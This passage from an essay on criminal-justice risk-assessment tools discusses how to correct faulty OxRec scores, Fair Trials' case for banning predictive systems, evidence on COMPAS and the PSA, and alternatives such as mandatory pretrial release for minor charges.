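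The Dutch ministry is dealing differently with another error in the criminal justice system. Some final criminal judgments appear to contain the wrong name, because the identity in official records does not match the one in the judgment. In July 2026 the ministry sent parliament its second progress report on these cases (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid*, 2026). The number of errors is uncertain. In *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK) aan de Minister* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), a member of parliament asked whether there were 876 confirmed errors and signs of about 50,000 more.

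Officials can check for a wrong name by comparing two records. Recalculating OxRec's scores from stored answers would reveal the wrong categories just as easily, but it would not show which decisions they changed. That uncertainty could be a reason to give the affected people the benefit of the doubt.

The number of people affected may be manageable. If the simulated error rate held in practice, the category for any new offence was too high in about 5,800 of the assessments from 2023 and 2024. Each person could get a letter with the old and corrected categories. If a reassessment then changed the advice, a court could reopen the case, and the prosecutor would have to show that the decision would have been the same anyway. At present, the defendant has to prove what the judge was thinking, as Loomis found.

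Courts should probably reopen sentences only to reduce them. More of the simulated scores were too low than too high, so correcting every score would also identify people whom courts may have treated too leniently. Lengthening their sentences because the state's software was faulty would punish them for an error they had no part in. An officer could still offer them more help or closer supervision where the existing sentence allows it.

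Mass correction can be expensive, and it is slow if each person has to bring a separate appeal. The British Parliament eventually quashed most of the remaining Post Office convictions with a single law, which was possible because figures from the Horizon accounting system had been central to the prosecutions. A risk score is usually one of several reasons for a decision, so a law that cancelled every decision made with OxRec would free many people whom the courts would have detained even without the score.

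### Doing without risk scores

If nobody can reliably correct a risk score, one option is not to produce it. Fair Trials' *Artificial intelligence (AI), data and criminal justice* calls for a complete ban on predictive, profiling and risk assessment systems in law enforcement and criminal justice. The group's earlier policy paper proposed strict rules for such systems and a ban only on those that could not meet the rules. Fair Trials regards the AI Act's ban on some crime predictions as partial, with significant exemptions.

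The first argument for a ban is that police records show whom the police have stopped, arrested and charged, so a tool that learns from them may direct officers back to the same people. Fair Trials cites the Dutch "Top 600", a list meant to predict which young people will commit certain crimes. A third of those on it are of Moroccan descent, and many say the police have followed and harassed them. The figure does not prove that the selection was unfair, since that depends on who was left off the list and why. But like the driver whom patrols keep stopping, these young men may have no decision to appeal.

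Fair Trials also argues that acting against people before they have committed a crime undermines the presumption of innocence, especially when the action is based on their neighbourhood or the people they know. Lasagni and Contissa argue more narrowly from the European rule that a court may presume things against a defendant as long as he has a real chance to rebut them. If a high score puts him at a disadvantage and he cannot in practice show that it is wrong, they argue, the score may work as a presumption that he cannot rebut.

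This is a strong argument against giving a score much weight, but it applies to a judge's hunch too. Banning the software would not stop judges from predicting who will reoffend, because the law often requires it. A judge's impression would replace the COMPAS decile, and the evidence that judges predict well unaided is weak. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated large gains from using an algorithm at bail hearings, but only in simulations. Lasagni and Contissa mention Lucas County, Ohio, where more defendants were released without bail after the county adopted the PSA in 2015, and released defendants committed significantly fewer crimes. Other changes in the county may have contributed, and the randomised trial in Dane County found no such improvement.

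Adensamer and Klausner cite a finding that COMPAS is no more accurate or fair than laypeople. If that is right, a ban might not reduce accuracy much. It would replace one bias applied across all cases with the varying biases of many individual decision-makers, each of which would affect fewer people but be harder to detect or correct.

A legislature that dislikes both kinds of forecast can reduce the number of decisions that need one. For instance, it could require pretrial release for everyone charged with shoplifting, unless there is evidence of a specific problem, such as a threat to a witness. The 22-year-old would go home without a score, and if the prosecutor alleged a threat, his lawyer could dispute it like any other factual claim. Some people released this way would steal again before their trials, and the legislature would have to accept this openly. It may be unwilling to accept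 repeat offenses when the charge is serious violence, and someone would still have to estimate the risk in those cases.

A ban on scoring defendants would also permit software that examines the authorities. In an earlier paper, Fair Trials welcomed the idea of analysing police and court decisions for patterns of error or discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues did something similar for bail decisions. A court could run such an analysis every year and show its judges the results, without scoring any defendant.
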